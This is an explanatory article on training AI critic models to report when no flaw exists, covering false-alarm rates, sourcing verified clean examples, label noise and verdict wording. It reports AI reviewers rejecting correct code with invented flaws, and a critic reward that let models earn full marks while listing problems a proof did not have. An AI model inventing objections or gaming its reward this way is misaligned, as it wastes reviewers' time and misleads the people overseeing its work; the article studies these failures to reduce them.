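# Training critic models to report that no flaw exists

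## What a critic is and why it objects to correct work

A critic is a model that reads the output of another model and reports what is wrong with it, or reports that nothing is. The output may be a summary, a proof, code or an answer in a chat. Most critics today are large language models that write their reports in ordinary prose, for example by quoting the faulty passage and commenting on it.

Developers want critics because people increasingly cannot check what models produce. Training an assistant usually depends on people rating its answers, and a rater who overlooks an error will reward it. Reviewers already miss errors in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues found that contractors hired by OpenAI to review model-written programs caught far fewer planted bugs than critic models did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience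 in Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each program. A critic can help such a reviewer because confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. But if the flaw does not exist, the reviewer either spends time establishing that or believes the critic and marks good work as bad.

Supervised fine-tuning is one of the two main ways developers train critics. They take a model that has already learnt to predict text and train it further on examples that each pair an output with a person's critique of it. The model learns to produce the kind of critique in the examples and gets no practice in any other kind.

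In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own critiques, something grades them, and training makes the highly graded ones more likely. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic, CriticGPT, this way. Contractors rated several critiques of the same code, a second model (the reward model) learnt to predict their ratings, and the team trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

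### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

Whether a critic is right depends on what counts as a flaw. Here a flaw is a defect serious enough, by some stated standard, that the critic should report it, and a clean output has no flaws. A nitpick is an objection that is true but too minor to count as a flaw. An invented flaw is a reported defect that does not exist. A clean verdict is a report that the critic found no flaws. An output can be flawed or clean, and the critic can report a flaw or give a clean verdict, so there are four possible outcomes.

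| | The output has a flaw | The output is clean |
|---|---|---|
| The critic objects | flaw caught | false alarm |
| The critic gives a clean verdict | miss | correct clean verdict |

*ProofCouncil* (2026), an account of a language-model agent that attempts open mathematical problems, describes real cases of three of these outcomes. On one problem, a critic with no memory of earlier rounds rejected every version of a proof that human referees also judged incomplete, so the critic caught a flaw. On another, the critic missed a flaw when it accepted a proof that the referees rejected because it rested on a technical assertion its references did not prove. On a third, the critic rejected the solution at every stage, although the referees judged it correct up to minor revisions. That rejection is a false alarm only if the standard doesn't count the need for minor revisions as a flaw; otherwise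 it is a catch.

Researchers have no settled names for these outcomes, so a reader comparing papers has to check which verdict each team calls "positive". Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, treat approval as the positive verdict, so their "false negative" is a false alarm. Researchers who treat a flag as the positive verdict call the same event a "false positive".

Three measures follow from the table:

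- Recall is the share of flawed outputs that the critic reports: flaws caught, divided by flaws caught plus misses.
- The false alarm rate is the share of clean outputs to which the critic objects: false alarms, divided by false alarms plus correct clean verdicts.
- Precision is the share of objections that are right: flaws caught, divided by flaws caught plus false alarms.

Recall is calculated only from flawed outputs and the false alarm rate only from clean ones, so neither depends directly on how many of each there are. Precision is calculated from both, so it depends on the base rate of flaws, which is the share of outputs that are flawed. With recall *r*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, precision is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

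Take a critic with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, and give it 1,000 outputs.

| | 500 of 1,000 flawed | 50 of 1,000 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught | 400 | 40 |
| Misses | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Correct clean verdicts | 450 | 855 |
| Precision | 400 / 450 = 89% | 40 / 135 = 30% |
| Share of clean verdicts that are right | 450 / 550 = 82% | 855 / 865 = 99% |

The critic is the same in both columns. Nine in ten of its objections are correct when a developer tests it on a balanced set, but only three in ten are correct for a user whose outputs are mostly good. The 99% in the last row also makes the critic look better than it is, because 95% of those outputs were already clean.

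When flaws are rare, as in this example, a developer can improve precision more by reducing false alarms than by raising recall. At a base rate of 5%, raising recall from 80% to 100% increases precision only from 30% to 34%. Halving the false alarm rate to 5% instead increases it to 46%.

In practice the figures can be much worse. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 automatic evaluators that check the output of MagicSchool, a suite of AI tools for schools. On a benchmark of synthetic cases, the evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were correct. After recalibration they raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct. These are a company's figures for its own product, but the conclusion that even a 1% false alarm rate can swamp rare failures follows from arithmetic alone. If one output in a thousand is flawed, an evaluator with that rate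 raises about ten false alarms for every real flaw.

A critic with low precision wastes the time of whoever has to read its objections. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a paper on finding software defects with language models, reports that the open-source project curl permanently ended its programme of paying for security bug reports after AI-generated submissions drove the share that maintainers could confirm below 5%.

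### Where the false alarms come from

One cause is training data that includes no correct work. A critic trained only on critiques of flawed work can learn which flaw to name, but it has no examples from which to learn what a verdict of "no flaw" looks like or when to give one.

Developers have practical reasons for leaving clean outputs out of a critic's training data. McAleese and colleagues got most of their training data by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code, partly because many unaltered answers contain no severe issue and so do less to improve critiques. A planted bug also gives raters something definite to check a critique against. The team included some unaltered code, but raters agreed with each other less about critiques of it, and critics trained only on such code did much worse. Clean examples are therefore harder to use and less informative about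 flaws, so a team that wants a critic with high recall will be tempted to include too few of them.

Reinforcement learning can amplify an imbalance in the training data. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), a model learning to judge mathematical solutions from unbalanced data soon drifted towards labelling all of them false. Sampling correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers fixed this.

The other cause is a reward that the critic can earn only by objecting. Suppose a critic earns a point for each real flaw it reports and nothing for a clean verdict. When an output is probably fine, objecting still has a small chance of earning a point and a clean verdict has none, so training pushes the critic to object however unlikely the flaw is.

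Such a rule can arise unintentionally. *Critique-RL* (2025) tested critics whose reward depended on what a second model did with their advice. When the reward put weight on correcting wrong answers, the critics' suggestions became more aggressive, and the risk grew that the second model would change a right answer into a wrong one. In the first stage of *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the reward checked whether the critic gave a proof the right score but ignored its reasons, so a critic could earn full marks on a flawed proof while listing problems that the proof did not have. The counts in the table above would treat that as a caught flaw, even though the critique would mislead a reader who tried to repair the proof.

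Selecting critics by recall alone has a similar effect. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims are more likely to catch the bug, and that models which invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. CriticGPT invented flaws and nitpicked far more than human reviewers did.

A critic can lean toward false alarms or toward missed errors, depending on its training and its task. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the critic read another model's answer and could agree or object. In every pairing of models, critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they made up objections to right ones, mostly because they adopted the first model's framing without checking it.

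### Early work: asking whether there is anything to criticise

The idea of training a model to judge whether an output deserves criticism at all, separately from writing the criticism, goes back at least to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). The paper's design is still instructive, although its setup is now dated. It used GPT-3-type models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and the main task was to summarise one aspect of a short text.

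Labellers at OpenAI read a passage and a model's summary of it, rated the summary from 1 to 7 and wrote critiques. They had to write at least one critique for any rating below 7. If they wrote none, the summary counted as "uncritiqueable". The researchers used these labels to train the model to answer yes or no when asked if there were any critiques to make, and used its probability of "yes" as a score. They also built four artificial tasks with exact answers, such as adding six-digit numbers, and trained each model on 100,000 yes-or-no examples, exactly half of them with wrong answers.

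The model practised writing critiques only on answers already marked as flawed, because in the training text a critique always came after a "yes". In tests, the researchers forced it to write a critique even when the answer was perfect. The yes-or-no score was meant to decide whether to ask for a critique, so anyone who used the critiques without the score would have had a critic that always objects.

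On one of the artificial tasks, multiple-choice questions about a text, the models had more trouble telling whether there was a wrong answer than naming it. Once they knew there was one, they were close to perfect at naming it.

Better models leave a critic less to find. Labellers found nothing to criticise in under 15% of the weakest models' summaries and in over 30% of the strongest models'. This change lowers precision only slightly. If the share of flawed outputs fell from 85% to 70%, the precision of the critic in the worked example would fall from 98% to 95%. Precision starts to fall steeply only once the large majority of outputs are clean.

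"Nothing to criticise" is a stricter test than "no significant flaw", since a single minor remark was enough to fail it. The percentages also depend on how hard the labellers looked. In a separate experiment on longer texts, labellers found something to criticise in 54% of the best model's summaries when working alone, and in 78% when shown eight machine-written critiques.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether the critiques helped people find real flaws or only led them to nitpick, using summaries in which a labeller had deliberately hidden a flaw. Other labellers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with help. The summary's author accepted about the same share of the labellers' critiques as valid in both cases (73% unaided, 71% with help). Most of the gain looks real, but the researchers conceded that some of the critiques people found with help were unimportant,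 and that a misleading critique of a good output may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one.

### Code reviewers that reject correct code

Later models still have this problem. Jin and Chen took more than 700 short Python tasks from three public collections (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs) and paired each task with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models read the task description and one program at a time and had to decide, without running any code, whether the program met the description. Because every task appears in both versions, a model cannot do well by always approving or always rejecting.

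Each model was tested with three prompts. The shortest required only a yes or no, and the second also required a brief explanation. The third required a verdict and, if the verdict was no, the reasons and a corrected program. The table shows the percentage of false alarms on the two larger collections.

| Model | HumanEval: verdict only | with explanation | with explanation and fix | MBPP: verdict only | with explanation | with explanation and fix |
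|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |

Every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs even with the shortest prompt. Every model rejected more with the fullest prompt, including on QuixBugs. An explanation alone more than doubled GPT-4o's false alarm rate on both collections, but it lowered Mistral's rate, and Gemini's on HumanEval.

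The stricter prompts did catch more bugs. On MBPP, GPT-4o's misses fell from 19 to about zero as the prompt grew, but its false alarms rose from 184 to 451, or about fourteen extra rejections of correct code for each miss avoided. On HumanEval, it missed four buggy programs with the shortest prompt and none with the fullest. If only 5% of programs were buggy, its precision at those HumanEval rates would be 16% with the shortest prompt and 7% with the fullest.

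A request for a fix probably makes a model stricter because it hints that something needs fixing. Jin and Chen allow for this when they note that a prompt may change the standard a model applies. Reasoning is a less likely cause, because both longer prompts put the verdict before the explanation, so a model that writes straight through cannot have reasoned its way to a harsher judgement. Jin and Chen tried only one wording of each prompt, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. Changing the model can shift verdicts just as abruptly. Rohlfs and colleagues report that at MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade of the model behind the factual accuracy check cut the pass rate from 97% to 11% in a single day.

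Most of the objections were invented flaws. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In nearly half (48%), the model claimed a fault in the logic, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14% it added a requirement that was not in the description, in 13% it alleged a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where "at most" belonged), and in 12% it misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling these models to ignore such trivia would remove few of their false alarms. Some of GPT-4o's explanations contradicted its own verdict. In 93% of those 61 cases, it had rejected the program although its explanation supported accepting it, but GPT-4o was also the judge of these contradictions.

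Running the code prevents many false alarms. Jin and Chen took each rejection that came with a fix and ran the original and fixed programs on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix changed nothing or broke something. Averaged over the five models, this filter cut the false alarm rate under the fullest prompt from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, but it also let through a few more flawed programs. The comparison favors the filter, which could use tests that the critics never saw. Developers who have good tests also have less need for a critic that only reads the code.

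There is less evidence from outside code. *MMPCBench* (2026) tested seven image-and-text models on valid and flawed inputs and found that models with higher recall can also raise more false alarms. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), one model called correct database queries defective 47% of the time and two others never did, but with only fifteen queries, the differences between models were not statistically significant.

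The programs in the code study are short and self-contained, and all five reviewers are general-purpose models working from a prompt, none of them a current flagship. We can therefore infer little from the rates about how a critic trained on clean examples would behave. The rates also depend on the reference programs being correct. A plain-English description may allow more than one behaviour, and a task's tests may be incomplete, so some rejections that Jin and Chen counted as false alarms may have been fair.

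## Finding outputs that really are flawless

To teach a critic when to report that no flaw exists, a developer needs outputs that really are flawless. These are harder to confirm than flawed outputs. One demonstrated error, such as an input that crashes a program, proves that an output is flawed, but no single demonstration can prove that it contains no errors at all. A check that finds no errors may simply have missed them.

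*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a study of models that review code, describes a case from the web framework Django. The review procedure accepted a coding agent's patch (a proposed change to the code) because a generated test failed on the original code and passed on the patched code. But the test covered only part of the required behaviour, and the patch failed the official tests. A test can also fail correct code if it demands something the task does not require, but a developer can catch that by running the test on a known good solution.

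*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a labelling procedure that requires different evidence for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. Models from two families judged patches that had already passed their tests. A verdict of "incorrect" had to come with a script that exposed the fault when the researchers ran it. The researchers found 484 wrong patches. They left another 172 undetermined because no executed script backed the verdict, even though both families had called them incorrect. A "correct" verdict had no equivalent proof, so that label relied on the two families agreeing.

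### Outputs that pass tests

Tests are the easiest way to get evidence that code has no flaws, but passing them guarantees only that the program behaves as expected on the tested inputs.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied three coding tools' passing patches on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of these patches failed.

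They then had a language model write tests on which a patch and the developers' fix would behave differently, and it succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. One of these patches was meant to stop a geometry program from wrongly reporting imaginary coordinates. It turned off the check in the mode where the false reports occurred, so coordinates that actually were imaginary also got through.

Patches can behave differently without being wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and found 22 that were certainly wrong. From this they estimated that 11.0% of all passing patches are incorrect. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit that draws on the same data, reports that the researchers judged four of the other 55 correct and 51 uncertain. The 11.0% estimate counts the uncertain patches as correct, so the true share is probably higher.

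Stronger tests help, but only where there is correct work to check them against. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* added tests and kept each one only if both model families had called every patch it rejected incorrect. The remaining tests caught 264 of the 484 wrong patches. On 81 tasks the paper could add no tests, usually because every passing patch except the reference solution was wrong, which left no other correct patch to try a new test on.

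A developer can also check whether the tests catch errors. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends breaking the code on purpose, for example by changing a "less than" to a "greater than", and checking that at least one test fails. If all the tests still pass, they were not checking that part of the code.

Even a thorough set of tests may apply a weaker standard than the critic's users do. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers of open-source projects whether they would accept AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected roughly half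 of the passing ones, even after an adjustment for noise in their decisions. The AI agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and a maintainer may reject working code for reasons that would count as nitpicks under another standard. But a critic meant to serve such maintainers would learn the wrong standard if its developer labelled every passing patch flawless.

### Solutions with a correct final answer

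In mathematics and science, a developer can compare a solution's final answer with a reference answer, but this checks only the last line. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that derives *x* = −827 from a wrong equation, then states the correct answer, *x* = 73, in the next step. Another problem asked for the sum of two numbers, and a solution found the wrong pair but the right total, because 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 are both 29.

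*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models attempted problems from four collections, and annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the earliest wrong step in each solution. The researchers chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

| Collection | Right answers with a wrong step | Clean solutions on which the first three annotators agreed | Share of all solutions that are flawed |
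|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 3.5% | 95.9% | 52% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 18.8% | 91.9% | 59% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 85.0% | 66% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 80.1% | 76% |

On school problems, a correct answer is good evidence of a flawless solution, but a developer who relied on it for Omni-MATH would mislabel about half of the examples. Every model did worse on harder problems, and no model was much worse than the others.

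Newer models still make such errors, though the rates are not directly comparable. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. The researchers counted any false claim, even if nothing later depended on it, so a critic trained to report only significant flaws could rightly pass some of the 24.

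Even this count is uncertain. Physicists labelled most of the solutions, and two language models labelled all of them independently. The two sets of labels agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 95.6% of cases, but they agreed on whether the solution contained an error in only 79.3%. The lead author settled 16 of the 24 cases himself.

The reference answer may also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. A solution that reaches the same wrong answer would enter the training data as clean.

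### Work that people have checked

A person's approval covers more than a test does, but it guarantees only that this person noticed nothing serious. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of answers from ChatGPT's training data, most of them not code, that one contractor had rated flawless. Where its critique claimed a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again, this time with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they found that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

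The 24% is a share of the answers to which CriticGPT objected, so it is not the error rate of the whole set. If CriticGPT had objected to half of the answers, the flawed ones among them would make up 12% of the whole set, and any flaws it missed would add to that. The contractors may also have accepted some misleading critiques. The 6%, by contrast, may be too low, because it includes only flaws that a second reader noticed unaided.

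A single expert is not reliable either. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled correct and flawed solutions in several fields and had experts check them. Several clinicians labelled 222 model-written answers to medical questions chosen to be difficult. A single clinician who judged the same answers against those labels scored 0.55 for the verdict "correct" on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Approving every answer would have scored 0.44, since 62 of them were correct.

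More experts and more time don't necessarily uncover every flaw. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 136 issues that experts had found in 50 pull requests (sets of changes that a programmer asks a project to accept). Curators independently reviewed the same 50 pull requests several times. In each pass, they found real issues that the previous one had missed, with "no evidence of convergence".

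The researchers also compared the list with the comments of 20 automated review tools. In 41 places, at least three independent families of tools raised the same concern where the list had no entry. Many of these concerns were real bugs, including an off-by-one error that ten tools reported, while others were minor points that the experts may have left out on purpose. Agreement among tools is not proof of a flaw, because they can share the same systematic errors. At least three of the issues on the list were also wrong or debatable.

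Most of the researchers work for Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and the paper uses these gaps to argue for its own alternative to expert lists. Still, the examples are specific enough to take seriously. A developer who treated all code without a listed issue as clean would train the critic to overlook real bugs.

Zhang and colleagues instead watch whether programmers act on a tool's comments, but this does not identify clean code. More than half of the pull requests in their data showed no human activity after the tool's review, which might mean that the code was fine or that nobody looked.

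### The original of an output with a planted bug

Planting a bug also produces a candidate clean example. McAleese and colleagues asked the contractors who planted bugs to run a critic on each altered program and confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This pushed the contractors towards bugs that are hard to find.

A developer knows only that the unedited program lacks the planted bug. It is an ordinary ChatGPT answer, and any flaw the contractor overlooked in it is now in both versions. The original therefore needs the same checks as any other candidate.

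Starting from work that experts have already verified is safer. *FindTheFlaws* contains 191 verified solutions to difficult science questions and 191 flawed ones that experts wrote. This approach takes far more work per example, because someone has to confirm every step of the correct solution before anyone adds a flaw to it.

### What wrong clean labels cost

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 examples labelled clean, but 100 of them are flawed. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the critic to report no flaw in those 100. Reinforcement learning penalizes the critic for a false alarm whenever it catches one of those flaws.

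If the training data also hold 1,000 correctly labelled flawed outputs, the 100 mislabelled ones make up only 9% of all flawed outputs (100 of 1,100). But their flaws are mostly subtle, because they got past whatever check the developer used. If 200 of the 1,000 known flaws are equally subtle, a third of the outputs with subtle flaws (100 of 300) are labelled flawless, which trains the critic not to report those flaws.

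Labelling flawed outputs as clean does the most harm for kinds of flaw that checkers rarely notice. Suppose the critic gets a point only when its verdict matches the label. If more than half of the outputs with a flaw it can recognise are labelled clean, it scores best by calling all of them clean. Training can therefore teach a critic to ignore the flaws its human checkers usually missed, even if it could find them before training.

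Wrong labels also distort tests. On the same 1,000 examples, a critic with 80% recall and an actual false alarm rate of 5% would object to 45 of the 900 clean ones and, if it catches these flaws as often as others, to 80 of the 100 flawed ones. All 125 objections would count as false alarms, so its measured false alarm rate would be 12.5%. Raising its recall to 100% would increase the measured rate to 14.5%, making the critic look worse although it had improved.

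### Repeated checks and dropped cases

One remedy is to check each candidate several times. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidates are flawed, and each check catches 60% of the remaining flaws and never rejects a clean output.

| Checks passed | Outputs left | Flawed among them | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| 1 | 880 | 80 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 832 | 32 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 813 | 13 | 1.6% |

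These figures hold only if the flaws that one checker misses are no harder for the next checker to catch than other flaws. If every checker misses the same 40 of the 200 flaws, the share of flawed outputs cannot fall below 40 in 840, or 4.8%, however many checks the developer runs.

Model checkers share such blind spots, especially when the final answer is right. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) gives two examples in which the researchers had disrupted a solution's reasoning but kept its correct answer. One model solved the problem from scratch, confirmed the answer and never examined the order of the steps. Another noted that the steps were in reverse order, explained this away and gave full marks. Recchia and colleagues found that human annotators as well as models often missed subtle errors in arguments that reached the right conclusion.

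Giving a checker the reference answer does not fix this. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. Having the answer raised recall by about 30 percentage points on solutions with a wrong final answer, but showed no sign of helping on solutions that contained a false step and still had the right answer.

The researchers then gave seven of the models wrong reference answers. When the reference matched a flawed solution's own wrong answer, the models flagged the solution 66 points less often. When a clean solution was paired with a wrong reference, they flagged it 58 points more often, and in 83% of the new cases they placed the supposed error in an intermediate step. A bad reference answer can therefore make a checker pass flawed work and report flaws that don't exist in clean work. It is better to have the checker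 judge the reasoning without the reference answer and to compare the answers separately. The two model families that labelled the coding patches worked this way, without seeing the reference solution or the tests. DeepSeekMath-V2 also automated much of its checking.

When checkers disagree, a developer can drop the example. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three annotators and added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed. Recchia and colleagues set aside the 97 of 319 medical examples that their experts had not marked as reliable.

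The examples that remain are more trustworthy, but they are also easier. Going by the table of mathematics problems above, if Zheng and colleagues had kept only the solutions on which the first three annotators agreed, they would have lost 4% of their clean solutions to school problems and 20% of those on Omni-MATH. A strict filter therefore leaves clean verdicts mainly on work that is plainly right. A critic trained on them gets little practice at accepting unusual methods or long arguments that are sound, even though it is likely to object to these.

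Using an existing critic as the filter makes this worse. If a developer drops every candidate the critic flags, the dataset loses exactly those clean outputs on which the critic raises false alarms. A person should rule on each objection instead. In McAleese and colleagues' experiment, about three-quarters of CriticGPT's objections to "flawless" answers did not lead reviewers to lower the rating substantially. Answers that pass such a review are more valuable for training than answers no critic flagged, because they are examples of the critic's mistakes.

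### Shortcuts and matched pairs

Even with correct labels, a critic can learn the wrong lesson if clean and flawed examples differ in some way unrelated to the flaws. In Zheng and colleagues' data, 52% of the solutions to school problems are flawed, compared with 76% of those to Omni-MATH problems. A critic trained on data with these proportions could improve its score by treating a problem's difficulty as a sign of a flaw. Length also differs, with flawed Omni-MATH solutions averaging 8.6 steps and clean ones 7.4.

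A difference in source between flawless and flawed examples is more dangerous. If a developer takes flawless solutions from textbooks and flawed ones from a language model, the critic can label every solution correctly by recognising its source, without checking any of the reasoning. Once deployed, this critic would review only model outputs and would object to all of them.

Matched pairs keep a critic from judging answers by difficulty, length or source. Each pair consists of a clean and a flawed answer to the same task, in the same style and at nearly the same length, so that the flaw is the only important difference. A critic that relies on these other features gives both answers the same verdict and is right about exactly one, so it has to respond to the flaw to do better than chance. A developer can make such a pair by checking a program, planting a bug in a copy, and putting both versions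 into the training data.

The edit may leave traces, such as a change in style around the planted bug. McAleese and colleagues looked for these by training classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces. Larger models did steadily better, but they may have been recognising the bugs themselves. A developer can run a simpler version of this test on any training set by giving a simple classifier only the length, source and formatting of each example. If it predicts the labels better than chance, a critic can use the same features.

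Planted bugs also differ from the mistakes models make naturally. In McAleese and colleagues' data, planted bugs were more severe on average and harder to spot than natural errors that contractors had already caught. CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Recchia and colleagues warn that the flaws they introduced may not resemble those in real use. A critic trained only on pairs made by planting flaws may report no flaw in outputs that contain ordinary errors.

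A developer can reduce this risk by building some pairs in the opposite direction, starting with a model's own mistake and repairing it with the smallest possible change. The flaw is then natural, but someone still has to check the whole repaired output, because the original may have had other flaws and the repair may have introduced new ones.

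## Writing the clean verdict that the critic learns to give

Once a developer has outputs that appear flawless, someone must write the report that the critic should give on each one. In supervised fine-tuning, this report is called the target, because training makes the critic more likely to produce it. The writer must decide which defects are too minor to report, how the critic should say that it found no flaws, and how much of its checking it should write out.

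### How strict the standard is

"No error of any kind", "no significant issue" and "nothing that changes the result" can lead to different labels for the same output.

| Worst defect in the proof | No error of any kind | No significant issue | Nothing that changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter stands for two quantities, but the meaning is clear | flawed | clean | clean |
| An important step is true but has no justification | flawed | flawed | clean |
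| The final result is wrong | flawed | flawed | flawed |

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proofs have a serious flaw and another 300 have only a slip of notation. A critic that objects to exactly these 400 makes no mistakes under the strictest standard. If a clean verdict means only "no significant issue", the same critic raises 300 false alarms on 900 clean proofs, so its false alarm rate is 33% and its precision is 25%.

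Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, had experts grade errors in model-written proofs as fatal or recoverable. A fatal error breaks the whole argument, while a recoverable one is a local problem, such as a notation slip, that a small correction would repair. One of the proofs is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves around a given area. The experts marked one error as fatal because the proof assumes that the only candidate found is the minimum, without proving that a minimum exists. They marked an inconsistent sign convention in an earlier step as recoverable.

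Kong and colleagues count a proof as correct only if it has neither kind of error. They would still count this proof as flawed if someone closed the fatal gap but left the sign convention alone, although they accept that a recoverable error need not invalidate a proof. Their standard also requires distinguishing a notation slip, which counts as an error, from a harmless choice of notation. Strong models often misjudge such cases. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict.

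If experts record two grades instead of a single label of "correct" or "incorrect", a developer can use the same annotations to work out which proofs are clean under the strict standard and which are clean under a looser one, without going back to the experts.

The choice of standard matters at least as much in code review. *CR-BENCH* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) had models review pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. Another model then sorted the review comments into those that found the known bug, valid suggestions about something else, and noise. When GPT-5.2 reviewed 174 pull requests in a single pass, only 3.6% of its comments found the known bug, but 84% either found it or made a valid suggestion. The valid suggestions range from remarks on style to unhandled edge cases, so some are nitpicks and others are real flaws that the benchmark doesn't list.

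A developer needs to apply one standard for what counts as a flaw across the labels, the prompt and the targets. This is easy to get wrong. Pereira and colleagues told their reviewers to ignore style and formatting, but also let them report "low" severity issues, which one of the prompts defines as minor. A model could follow these instructions exactly and still object to code that has no significant flaw.

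### The form of the verdict

The simplest clean verdict is a single line that reads "correct". Kong and colleagues have the critic write an assessment of the proof, then a list of errors, then the number of the first wrong step. For a flawless proof, the list is empty and the number is −1. Pereira and colleagues' reviewers return a list of comments, or empty square brackets if they found nothing.

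If a reply states the verdict in several places, the developer has to make sure those statements agree in every training target. Otherwise the critic can learn to call a proof fully correct and then list complaints about it. Kong and colleagues determine a critic's verdict mainly from its list of errors, and use the step number only for a simple vote between repeated checks.

In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a larger model criticises a smaller model's wrong solutions, and the smaller model then rewrites them. The critic reads each solution in numbered segments and replies "SEGMENT: NONE" if it can't identify a genuine error. The researchers tell it not to flag attempts that the smaller model later abandons, unnecessarily long routes, or sloppy notation that doesn't change the mathematics. They also tell it that "a wrong location is worse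 than none", because the smaller model starts its rewrite after the last error the critic lists.

These instructions are a good model for a prompt because they name the nitpicks to leave out. But they don't prevent the critic from inventing flaws. In a test without the reference answer, a second model judged that between 73% and 81% of the errors the critic listed were real.

The "NONE" replies would also make poor training examples of clean verdicts, because they would teach a critic to miss flaws. During training, the critic sees only solutions with a wrong answer or no answer. If the answer is wrong, "NONE" means that the critic couldn't find the error, which is closer to an abstention than a clean verdict.

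An explicit phrase is still safer than an empty list, because a failed reply can also produce an empty list. In the same method, a program discards any error report that the length limit cuts off. If no complete report remains, the program treats the solution as if the reply had been "NONE". This does little harm there, because the smaller model gets its ordinary training on that solution. In a code review tool, the same rule would turn an unfinished review into an approval.

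A developer can instead ask the model a separate yes-or-no question before requesting a critique, as Saunders and colleagues did. But they trained it to write critiques using only flawed answers, so it never learnt to examine an output in detail and conclude that it was fine.

### A second pass that discourages the clean verdict

A prompt can allow a clean verdict but still discourage it. Pereira and colleagues compared their single-pass reviewer with one based on Reflexion, a method in which a model revises its own earlier answer. On the first pass, they told the Reflexion reviewer to report only issues it was confident were real bugs. On the next pass, they told it that its previous review "likely MISSED important bugs" and to keep any issue it was unsure about. It could return an empty list only if it was "absolutely certain" there were no bugs.

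The burden of proof is therefore on the objection in the first pass and on the clean verdict in the second. The prompt always includes the claim about missed bugs, so even a reviewer that correctly found nothing the first time is told that it probably missed something.

| Reviewer | Recall | Useful comments for each noise comment | Noise comments per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 27.0% | 5.11 | 1.2 |
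| GPT-5.2, Reflexion | 32.8% | 1.95 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 mini, single pass | 18.4% | 2.89 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 mini, Reflexion | 27.6% | 0.91 | 4.5 |

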